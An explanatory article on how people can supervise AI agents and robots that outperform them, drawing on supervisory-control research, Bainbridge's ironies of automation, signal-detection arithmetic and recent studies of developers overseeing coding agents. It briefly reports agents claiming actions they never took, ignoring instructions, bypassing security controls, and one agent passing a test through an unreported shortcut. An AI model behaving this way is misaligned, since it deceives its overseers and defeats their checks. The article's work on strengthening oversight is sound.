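# How people can supervise robots and AI systems that may outperform them

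## Supervisory control and what changes when the machine is better

In supervisory control, a machine does a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Pilots work this way with an autopilot, and operators with an automated power station. Programmers and office staff now do the same with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser, files or payment systems to carry out a task over many steps. The supervisor is the person responsible for monitoring, correcting or directing the machine. This job is awkward because people often automate a task because the machine does it better than they do, and then ask a person to check the machine.

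*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, gives a stricter engineering definition. In supervisory control, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop. A control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing with a target and correcting, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A supervised system therefore has two loops. The inner loop runs between the computer and the task without waiting for human input, while the outer loop runs through the person and is much slower.

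Several fields study this arrangement. Human factors engineering studies how well people and equipment work together, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in aircraft and industrial plants. Interaction design studies how the design of computer systems affects what people do with them. Psychology studies how people notice, remember and judge. Management research studies how a manager keeps control of work after handing it to a subordinate, and economics studies delegation to someone who knows more than the person delegating and may want something different. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that lessons from management and economics apply only partly to AI agents. A manager can learn something by asking a subordinate "do you see why this matters", but a conversation with an AI agent doesn't guarantee that its later behaviour will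 change.

### The five functions of a supervisor

The usual list of a supervisor's tasks comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. His *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984) also lists detecting that the machine has failed or finished as a separate task, and *Automation*, a short later overview, does the same with diagnosis. The five-part version includes both in monitoring.

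Two cases show what the functions involve in practice. The first comes from *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), which describes a 60-minute competition run for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one person supervised four robots as they searched underground for objects. In the second, an invented case that recurs throughout, a company's AI agent makes 10,000 supplier payments a month, of which 1% are wrong.

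Planning happens before the machine starts. Someone decides what the robots should look for and what risks they may take, or which invoices the agent may pay and up to what amount. Teaching turns the plan into instructions that the machine can carry out. The robots' supervisor gave few instructions once the run was under way. Apart from driving the robots by hand, the supervisor only told one robot to drop two communication beacons and told another three times to return home. For the payment agent, teaching means writing a brief and setting permissions in the banking software.

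The robot supervisor spent most of the hour monitoring. This meant watching live video from two of the robots, reading reports of objects found and passing them on to DARPA, and, in the last five minutes, searching stored images for objects the robots had missed. The payment agent's supervisor looks at a list of payments and at complaints from suppliers. Intervening ranges from changing an instruction to a takeover, in which the supervisor takes direct control. The robot supervisor drove by hand only at the four launches and in five interventions, but the team judged those interventions crucial to the result. Learning comes afterwards, when the supervisor works out what went wrong and plans the next run differently.

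Researchers have begun to record how AI agents change this scheme. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced software developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised. Planning and the first round of teaching had merged, because a plan in plain language also serves as the instruction. Waiting had partly replaced monitoring; some developers started another agent, and one watched YouTube. Developers had added a separate stage for reviewing finished work. Learning now often meant updating a file of standing instructions that the agent reads next time. The researchers had shown participants Sheridan's scheme before they drew anything, so the drawings' resemblance to it is weak evidence, and their departures from it are more informative.

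The same study gives examples of how long and complex delegated tasks have become. In the observed sessions, developers had agents migrate a blog to a new database and build a website that analyses bid documents. In online discussions from May to August 2026, one developer described agents that ran "for days without interruption", but this is a single user's report and doesn't show how often such runs succeed.

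Baum and colleagues conclude that much of the supervisor's effort has to move to three of the five functions, planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards, and that the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask have to be fixed in advance. If the supervisor approves every step, the agent saves little work, but if she looks only at monthly totals, she finds harm after it has happened. Their argument is philosophical rather than empirical, though it fits what the developers did.

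### Human oversight

Writers on AI law and policy usually use the term "human oversight". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition requires one or more people to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. It grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, and the same group offers a template for documenting oversight arrangements.

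Oversight in this sense is narrower than supervisory control because it concerns risk and leaves out getting the machine to do useful work. It is also more demanding, because its effectiveness depends on how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. A person who signs off every payment without preventing any bad ones provides no effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition. At the lowest, the person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the next, the person detects particular errors and decides whether to override the machine by rejecting or replacing its output. At the highest, the person and machine together do better than either alone.

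### Three ways of outperforming a supervisor

A machine may work faster than its supervisor, have more knowledge or skill, or produce more work than she can read. Each of these removes a different part of her ability to supervise, though people often group all three together as "superhuman" performance.

The faster a failure develops, the less time a supervisor has to intervene. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that if an industrial process can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within a few seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, the response must be automatic. She thought that nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For AI agents, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks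 may not help once an agent has done something irreversible. A supervisor who correctly spots a fraudulent invoice an hour after the money has left the account is too late to stop the payment.

An agent's superior knowledge or skill can leave its supervisor unable to judge its work. She may have all afternoon to check whether the agent applied a foreign tax rule correctly and still be unable to tell, because she cannot interpret the evidence in front of her.

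When there are too many decisions to check, a supervisor can't give each one enough attention, even if no single check is hard or urgent. If checking one payment properly takes three minutes, checking 10,000 takes 500 hours, roughly what three full-time employees work in a month. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same problem inside a single task, where the agent's plans, tool calls and intermediate results arrive faster than its user can meaningfully review them.

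Each shortage needs a different remedy. Holding every payment for a day gives the supervisor time but doesn't improve her knowledge of tax law. Two more clerks help with volume, but if none of the three understands the contracts, they will approve the same bad payments more quickly. An expert may be able to judge the difficult cases but be unable to read them all. Real systems usually have all three shortages, which is a reason to ask which one a proposed safeguard relieves.

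### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers had automated normal operation and left a human operator responsible for handling abnormal conditions. Her short paper bases its argument on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own, and most later work on supervision starts from it.

The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. The operator's two remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone who can.

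When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so it needs unusual actions, and the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. But manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

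The operator also lacks current information. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of its state, including her predictions, her decisions and what she will need to do next. That picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A monitor who must suddenly act doesn't have that time. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985. Its crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, which contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet.

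Bainbridge argued that having the operator only monitor, and leaving the rest to others, also fails. People cannot watch for rare events for long, so an automatic alarm has to do it, and then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. The monitor also needs skill because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) puts her point, an unskilled person would not know what to look for.

The last step applies most directly to machines that outperform people. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the computer was given the job because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.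 Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

The takeover steps carry over best to AI agents whose work cannot pause. A developer who finds a fault in finished code can spend the morning working out again how the code works, and some of the developers Park and colleagues studied read the code or write the difficult parts themselves so that they keep understanding it. There is less time for this when an agent is making payments or a robot is moving. The "impossible task" also depends on two conditions that don't always hold: the check happens in real time, and checking a decision means making it again. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, and a clerk who doesn't understand contract law can still see that an agent has paid the same invoice twice. Bainbridge's argument shows that a weaker supervisor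 cannot check everything a stronger machine does, but it doesn't establish how much the supervisor can still catch.

### Counting what a supervisor catches

To answer that for a particular arrangement one needs a way of counting. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task: the supervisor gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act. Signal detection theory sorts the outcomes by whether the machine was wrong and whether the person flagged the case. Take the payment agent, and a reviewer, meaning a supervisor whose job at that moment is to accept or reject a finished output or proposed action. Suppose for the moment that she can look at all 10,000 payments, and that the numbers come out like this:

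| | Payment is wrong (100) | Payment is right (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer flags it** | Hit: 80 | False alarm: 495 |
| **Reviewer lets it pass** | Miss: 20 | Correct rejection: 9,405 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, here 1%. The hit rate is the share of wrong payments that the reviewer flags, 80%, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right payments that she flags, 5%. A false override occurs when she rejects a right payment because of a false alarm. Judging a reviewer requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags every payment has a perfect hit rate but does nothing to separate wrong payments from right ones.

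Two properties of the reviewer lie behind these rates. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong payments from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence she demands before flagging one. The standard measures are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. They assume that the evidence for right and for wrong payments follows two normal curves of equal width, which is a convenient simplification. For this reviewer d′ is about 2.5 and c about 0.4. If she becomes stricter about evidence and c rises to 1, with d′ unchanged, she catches only 60 of the wrong payments but flags just 123 right ones. If she becomes more suspicious and c falls to 0, she catches 89 and flags about 1,060. An instruction to "be more careful" may do no more than move her along this line. Better information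 or training can raise d′ itself.

The three kinds of outperformance affect the reviewer's work differently. A machine with more knowledge than the reviewer lowers her sensitivity, because its wrong payments look to her like its right ones. A faster machine can leave the table unchanged but make her hits worthless if they come after the money has gone. With high volume, she never sees most cases. At three minutes per payment, she can review 3,200 of the 10,000 payments in 160 working hours. If she picks them at random and keeps her 80% hit rate, she catches about 26 of the 100 wrong payments.

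A fall in the agent's error rate also makes the reviewer's flags less reliable, even if her skill doesn't change. In the table, she flags 575 payments, and 80 of those flags are correct, or about one in seven. If the agent improves until only 0.1% of its payments are wrong and she stays exactly as good as before, she catches 8 of the 10 wrong payments but still flags about 500 that are fine, so only about one flag in 63 is correct.

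## Deciding what the supervisor is there to do

A supervisor's hit rate means little until someone has decided which failures she is there to catch. Designers can easily skip this decision. Passi and Singh (2026) report in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the agent products they observed mostly give users ways to intervene, such as confirmation prompts, and do less to help them understand what the agent has done. Prompts are often easier to build than features that explain the agent's actions. It is safer to start by listing the failures that matter, asking whether a person could prevent each one, and then placing the person before, during or after the machine's action.

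The payment agent can illustrate this procedure. It reads invoices from an inbox, matches each one with a purchase order and a delivery record, works out the tax, picks the supplier's bank account and sends the money. One accounts clerk has 160 hours a month to supervise it. Suppose that of the 100 wrong payments in a typical month, 40 pay an invoice a second time, 35 are for the wrong amount and 20 include the wrong tax. The other five go to a fraudster who sent a forged notice that a supplier had changed banks.

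### Listing the failures

People who use agents every day remember only some of what goes wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed them on a delegated task. Only 36 described a specific failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure the researchers had collected from Reddit posts. When the researchers then showed participants written scenarios, each of the 23 kinds had happened to at least one of them. Excessive flattery had happened to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A company that wants a full list of failures should therefore start from complaints, refunds, incident records and published lists, and show these to the people who do the work.

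The 23 kinds include failures in how an agent behaves that a list of wrong outputs would leave out. An agent may report an action it never took, work outside its task, bypass a security control or keep running without making progress. For example, the payment agent might mark an invoice as paid when the bank had rejected the transfer.

Participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, ratings of seriousness and ease of noticing had a correlation of −0.61. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind, and Mittal and colleagues did not measure detection. They are still a reason not to rank failures by how often people complain, since suppliers who are paid twice may say nothing.

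Some failures appear only across many cases. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report that a working group on hiring software separated individual risks from aggregate ones, such as long-term discrimination. The payment agent could pay small suppliers a week later than large ones while keeping every payment within its contract terms. Paying small suppliers later is a fifth failure on the list, although it doesn't add to the 1% of payments that are wrong.

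### Asking whether a person could prevent each one

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a supervisor is effective at reducing risk if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an organisation that ignores her objections.
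- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests their due weight. A racist who supervises university admissions software could meet the other three conditions and make its decisions worse.

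They argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If a company puts a clerk in charge of preventing a failure she can't see or stop, it has someone to blame but no protection against the failure.

These conditions come from conceptual argument, and no experiment shows that meeting them is enough. Sterz and colleagues also leave "sufficient" knowledge and power deliberately vague, because different jobs need different amounts. The conditions are most useful for finding what is missing, since one clear "no" means that the arrangement will fail for that kind of error. For the payment agent the answers might look like this:

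| Failure | Could the clerk know? | Could she stop it? | Would she be in a state to act? | Would she want to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice paid twice (40) | Yes, by searching past payments | Yes, and the money usually comes back later | No, if she has to scan 10,000 lines | Yes |
| Wrong amount (35) | Yes, by comparing invoice, order and delivery | Yes, and a credit note can often fix it later | Only for a small selection | Mostly, though a hold annoys the supplier |
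| Wrong tax (20) | No, she has no tax training | Yes, until the company files its tax return | Yes | Yes |
| Forged bank details (5) | Only by phoning the supplier | Only before the money leaves | Yes, for a few calls a day | Doubtful, if her bonus rewards prompt payment |
| Small suppliers paid late | Only from monthly figures | Yes, by changing the agent's instructions | Yes | Only if her employer wants it fixed |

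Each weak answer needs a different fix. The clerk has the knowledge and power to stop invoices being paid twice but can't stay attentive enough, so software should do the searching. Catching the tax errors requires another person. For forged bank details, her motive is the weak point. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who must pick the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. They add that accountability can backfire, because a supervisor who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. The company could stop counting prompt payment towards the clerk's bonus and ask her for the same short note whether she holds or releases a payment.

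### Placing the person before, during or after the action

A supervisor can set instructions and limits before the machine starts, watch it or approve its steps while it works, or audit the results afterwards. The choice depends mainly on when the evidence becomes available and whether anyone can undo the harm.

A person needs to check for the forged bank details while the payment is being processed, before the money is sent, because it is hard to recover afterwards. The decisive evidence comes from calling a number the company already had on file. If 60 payments a month go to an account that has changed since the last payment, and each call takes ten minutes, the clerk needs ten hours a month for the calls.

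A rule written in advance can block any payment with the same supplier, invoice number and amount as an earlier one. Another can hold any payment that differs from its purchase order by more than 2%. If this rule holds 300 payments a month and each takes three minutes to check, the clerk needs another 15 hours a month. A specialist can check tax after payment, by reviewing foreign invoices before the company files its return. Late payment to small suppliers can be seen only in the monthly figures, so someone has to review those.

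Under this plan, the clerk handles exceptions and changed accounts, maintains the rules and checks a sample of the other payments. Nobody reads the full list. A separate calculation is needed to tell whether her decisions on the held payments make the results more accurate.

### Dividing the work between person and machine

Engineers have looked for a general method of dividing work between people and machines since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council. The report listed what each did better. People were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from examples and using judgement. Machines were better at responding fast, applying steady force, repeating routine work, holding information briefly, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer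 using these lists gives each task to whichever does it better.

The human side of the list is out of date, since AI systems now perceive patterns and recall facts well. If designers keep applying the rule, people get only the tasks that machines still do worse than they do, which is close to the arbitrary collection of leftovers that Bainbridge described. Comparing abilities also misses some good reasons for involving a person. The clerk phones suppliers because the call gives her evidence that the fraudster doesn't control, and she would be the right person to make the call even if the agent were better at spotting forged letters.

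Sheridan and William Verplank offered a finer instrument in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. They described ten levels of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does and how much say the person keeps. In the wording that later researchers usually use, the computer

1. offers no help;
2. offers a full set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one;
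5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts;
7. acts, then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only if she asks;
9. acts, and informs the person only if it decides to;
10. decides everything and ignores the person.

To use the scale, a designer has to settle details that the phrase "a human in the loop" leaves open. At level 5, a payment to a changed account waits until the clerk approves it. At level 6, it goes out after a day unless the clerk stops it. The two work similarly when the clerk is there to check, but if the clerk is off sick, level 5 delays paying a supplier and level 6 may pay a fraudster.

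One number can't describe a whole job, however. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For changed bank accounts, the agent can read every invoice and flag the change by itself, leave the choice to the clerk, and send the money automatically once she approves. The researchers advised judging a design first by its effects on the person's workload, understanding of the situation, manual skill and tendency to stop checking, and then by its reliability and the consequences of errors. They were wary of fully automating risky decisions, except where a person would have no time to respond.

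More recent schemes describe the person's role instead. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, cites a 2025 scale with five roles for the user of an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this scale, the designer chooses a role for each task. The clerk is an approver for changed accounts and an observer for most other payments.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to the whole approach in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), where "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that automating one part of a job changes the work that remains, and creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people who do it. Lists and levels are based on the assumption that the rest of the job stays the same. Clerks who paid invoices by hand came to know the suppliers, and some would have noticed an odd letterhead.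 The clerk who now makes the phone calls is less familiar with the suppliers. She also has new work, such as maintaining the rules and explaining to a supplier why the software has blocked its invoice.

The levels are still useful despite this objection, because a designer has to decide whether a payment waits for approval. She should then look at the job she has created and check it against the four conditions again. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to spend less effort on deciding who does what, and more on making the machine's activity easy to see and redirect.

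In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that a good design can be high on both. The ten levels can't describe such a design because they form a single line, on which more automation always means less control. A digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can change the settings. Similarly, two payment agents might both pay 10,000 invoices unaided, but only one might let the clerk set limits for each supplier and cancel any payment within a day.

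Shneiderman is right that the second agent gives the clerk more control with the same level of automation. The camera is a favourable example, though, because the photographer sees the picture at once and can take another. A cancel button gives the clerk causal power over 10,000 payments but doesn't help her identify which ones to cancel.

### Tool or teammate

Shneiderman also argues that designers should treat AI systems as powerful tools. Only people are responsible for what happens, and calling a machine a teammate obscures this. It also encourages designers to make machines imitate people, when computers are useful largely because they can do things that people can't. On this view, the payment agent needs a good control panel, clear records and a named person who is responsible for the result.

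Those who prefer the teammate view start from what joint work requires. Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), argued that partners must be able to predict and redirect each other, and share enough knowledge to notice when they have misunderstood each other. They presented these as difficult engineering requirements, without claiming that machines already met them. A recent version of the view appears in *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams. It finds that most systems for automated research give people supervisory roles such as scoping, auditing and approval, and calls for studying people and agents as a joint system in which each can correct the other's mistakes.

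The same paper includes a small test on ten research tasks, in which some versions of an agent had a tool for asking the user questions. The results suggested that agents could get better at recognising when to ask. But the only reply the agent received was an automatic message telling it to continue, so the test shows little about how much a knowledgeable person's answers would help.

On both views, people should be able to see and redirect what the machine does. The views differ most when the machine has information the person lacks. A good teammate would tell the clerk that her 2% rule keeps blocking a supplier whose contract allows a surcharge, while a conventional tool would keep applying the rule. The payment agent should speak up in such cases. On responsibility, the tool view is more convincing, because the agent cannot repay the money and the clerk needs to know that the absence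 of a warning doesn't mean someone has checked the payment.

### What supervisors of AI agents do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used software agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

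The developers put more of their effort in before the run. They wrote standing instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent, split large tasks into small ones they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the hardest piece of code themselves. The amount of preparation varied, and some developers accepted the default settings.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Many took shortcuts by using the agreed plan as a guide to what the agent had actually done, treating passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimming summaries. They trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in a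 programming language that had been unfamiliar a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could skip live monitoring because they had kept the tasks small. If they are right, the finding applies less to agents that run for days, which give their users fewer finished pieces to check. The interviewers also asked about work before, during and after a run, so the division into phases partly reflects their questions. Still, the developers Park and colleagues observed also did other things while their agents worked.

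Relying on later review is risky when the reviewer's checks can't reveal the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied greatly.

Passi and Singh found versions of the same problem in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the true average, so the result fell within the allowed margin and passed the test. The researchers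 discovered the shortcut only when they reconstructed what the agent had done.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. This quick check catches gross errors, but the plot can still look normal when every label is off by one video frame. An agent introduces this error if it overlooks that one programming language used there counts from zero and another from one.

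The laboratory ran its agents under test conditions and mostly examined the results afterwards, so the cases show which errors can get past which checks, but not how common those errors are. Samir Passi worked on both this study and the developer interviews, so the agreement between the two is not fully independent. The fly case suggests auditing how the payment agent reached some of its correct payments. An agent that copies last month's amount for a supplier whose bill rarely changes will look accurate until the price goes up.

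### Setting limits in advance

Limits set beforehand can also deal with harm that builds up over many actions, each of which looks reasonable. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose AI agent manages her calendar. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision. She might not have noticed the pattern even if she had approved the refusals one by one. To judge the pattern, she needs a standard that applies to the whole week, such as giving students priority, and the agent could have followed that standard from the start.

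One proposal is to write such standards down in four parts. For the payment agent, the purpose would be to pay valid invoices on time. The boundaries of its authority might exclude new suppliers and any payment above €20,000. The considerations for unclear cases might include treating small suppliers fairly. The escalation triggers would be situations in which the agent must stop and ask, such as a change of bank details. The supervisor then inspects the agent's work, discovers what she forgot to write down and revises the document.

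An agent can break a written limit. Of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues extracted from Reddit posts, 13% involved an agent ignoring an explicit instruction and 11.5% involved an agent departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents disobey, but they are a reason to put the most important limits somewhere other than the prompt. If the bank's own software refuses transfers above €20,000, the limit holds even when the agent misreads its instructions.

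Limits set in advance can't stop a bad payment that looks ordinary, such as a false invoice for the usual amount from a known supplier. They also handle exceptions poorly, such as a supplier that may have changed banks for a good reason and need its money today. And they depend on foresight. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can list every relevant consideration in advance, so they rely on repeated revision to fill the gaps. Revision works for the calendar, where the research leader can apologise and rebook, but it works less well where the first unforeseen failure does permanent damage.

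The documents can also come to replace the control they describe. A company can keep a detailed policy, a schedule of inspections and a record of revisions without anyone changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say their scheme makes it easier to spot but does not remove it. They also admit that a supervisor who gets no time or tools for inspecting and revising will fail at it.

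They conclude that companies should postpone high-risk uses where the technology can't yet make an agent follow such limits or let people check whether it did. A company can apply that advice to one type of payment at a time. It might let the agent pay known suppliers at accounts they have used before, and have a person make every payment to a new account until the bank's software can enforce the hold.

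## Working out whether a weaker reviewer improves a stronger system

A reviewer corrects some of a machine's errors and adds some of her own. To work out which effect is larger, let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those errors that she corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she makes wrong. Her h can't exceed her hit rate, and may be lower because she can flag a wrong payment and then replace it with another wrong amount. Her f can't exceed her false-alarm rate, and may be lower because she can flag a correct payment, look again and release it unchanged.

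Without review, the share of correct outputs is 1 − e. With review, it is

(1 − e)(1 − f) + e·h

where the first term covers the right outputs that she leaves alone and the second covers the errors that she repairs. Subtracting 1 − e gives the change in accuracy:

e·h − (1 − e)·f

Review therefore raises accuracy only if e·h exceeds (1 − e)·f, which is the same as saying that e must exceed f/(h + f). Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong payments and spoils 5% of the right ones. Her break-even point is an error rate of about 9.1%. If she reviews all 10,000 payments in a month, the results are as follows:

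| Wrong payments before review | Wrong payments she corrects | Right payments she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| 100 (1%) | 50 | 495 | 545 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 5 | about 500 | about 505 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. She slightly reduces the errors of an agent that gets one payment in ten wrong, but when the agent gets one in a hundred wrong, she leaves more than five times as many errors as it made. To break even at a 1% error rate while still correcting half of the errors, she could spoil no more than about one correct payment in 200. At a 0.1% error rate, the limit is about one in 2,000.

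In practice, h and f will change as the agent improves. The errors that remain after an upgrade may be the ones people find hardest to recognise, and people also miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. But a reviewer who expects few errors may also reject fewer correct payments. A company should therefore measure both rates again after a major change to the agent.

A reviewer can lower f by checking her suspicions before acting on them. The reviewer in the earlier signal detection table flagged 80 wrong payments and 495 correct ones. If she rejected every flagged payment, and the wrong ones were then corrected, the number of errors would rise from 100 to 515. If she instead spent ten more minutes on each flagged payment, and this cleared nine in ten of the false alarms and none of the hits, she would wrongly reject only about 50 correct payments, and the number of errors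 would fall from 100 to about 70. The second check would take 96 hours, on top of the 500 hours for her first reading of all the payments.

Giving her payments that are more likely to be wrong is easier. If 30 of the 300 payments that the 2% rule holds each month are wrong, e is 10% among them, and a reviewer with the same h and f as in the table above corrects 15 wrong payments and spoils 13 or 14 right ones. A net gain of one or two payments is barely worth the work, but she has the invoice, order and delivery record side by side, so she should beat those rates.

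### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy treats a late payment and a stolen one as equal. If a wrong payment costs L and a wrongly blocked one costs B, the condition becomes

e·h·L > (1 − e)·f·B

If the system gets 1% of payments wrong, the reviewer in the table corrects 50 payments and wrongly blocks 495. Review is then worthwhile only if a wrong payment costs more than 9.9 times as much as a wrongly blocked one. If the system gets only 0.1% wrong, a wrong payment has to cost about 100 times as much.

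The company also has to pay for her time, which comes to €15,000 for 500 hours at €30 an hour. If each wrongly blocked payment costs €20 in delay and apologies, the 495 of them add €9,900. The total is €24,900 to correct 50 payments, so an average wrong payment would have to cost about €500 to justify the review. A duplicate that the supplier pays back next month costs much less, but a payment to a fraudster may cost much more.

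Suppose each of the month's five forged bank notices diverts €15,000. The clerk phones the suppliers behind all 60 changed accounts, exposes four of the forgeries and wrongly blocks one genuine payment. Total errors fall from 100 to 97, so accuracy rises from 99.00% to 99.03%. The calls take ten hours and annoy one supplier, but they save the company €60,000.

If the agent became much better at matching invoices, the phone calls would be just as useful, because fraudsters would still forge letters. Reading all 10,000 payments would lose most of its value. As machines improve, a reviewer becomes less useful for raising accuracy and more useful for preventing a few costly failures. Her employer should judge her by the costly failures she prevents, since the calls would barely change the accuracy figures. Targeted checks like these work only where someone can say in advance which payments could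 be costly.

### Evidence from experiments

The condition implies that a person will improve a weak machine more easily than a strong one, and experiments support this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores, so a g of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

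| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all results | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

People did better at their tasks with help from the AI systems, but adding a person to a stronger AI system made the results worse. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to a reviewer's job.

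In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on both of two tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. Since e was 27% in both tasks, the difference must lie in h and f. People with the AI did 17 percentage points better on the birds than the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. On the hotel reviews, they spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the machine. This explanation fits both results, but their analysis didn't test it.

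The kind of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better party alone by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19, although that figure rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Accepting or rejecting a payment is a choice between fixed options, so it belongs to the less promising group.

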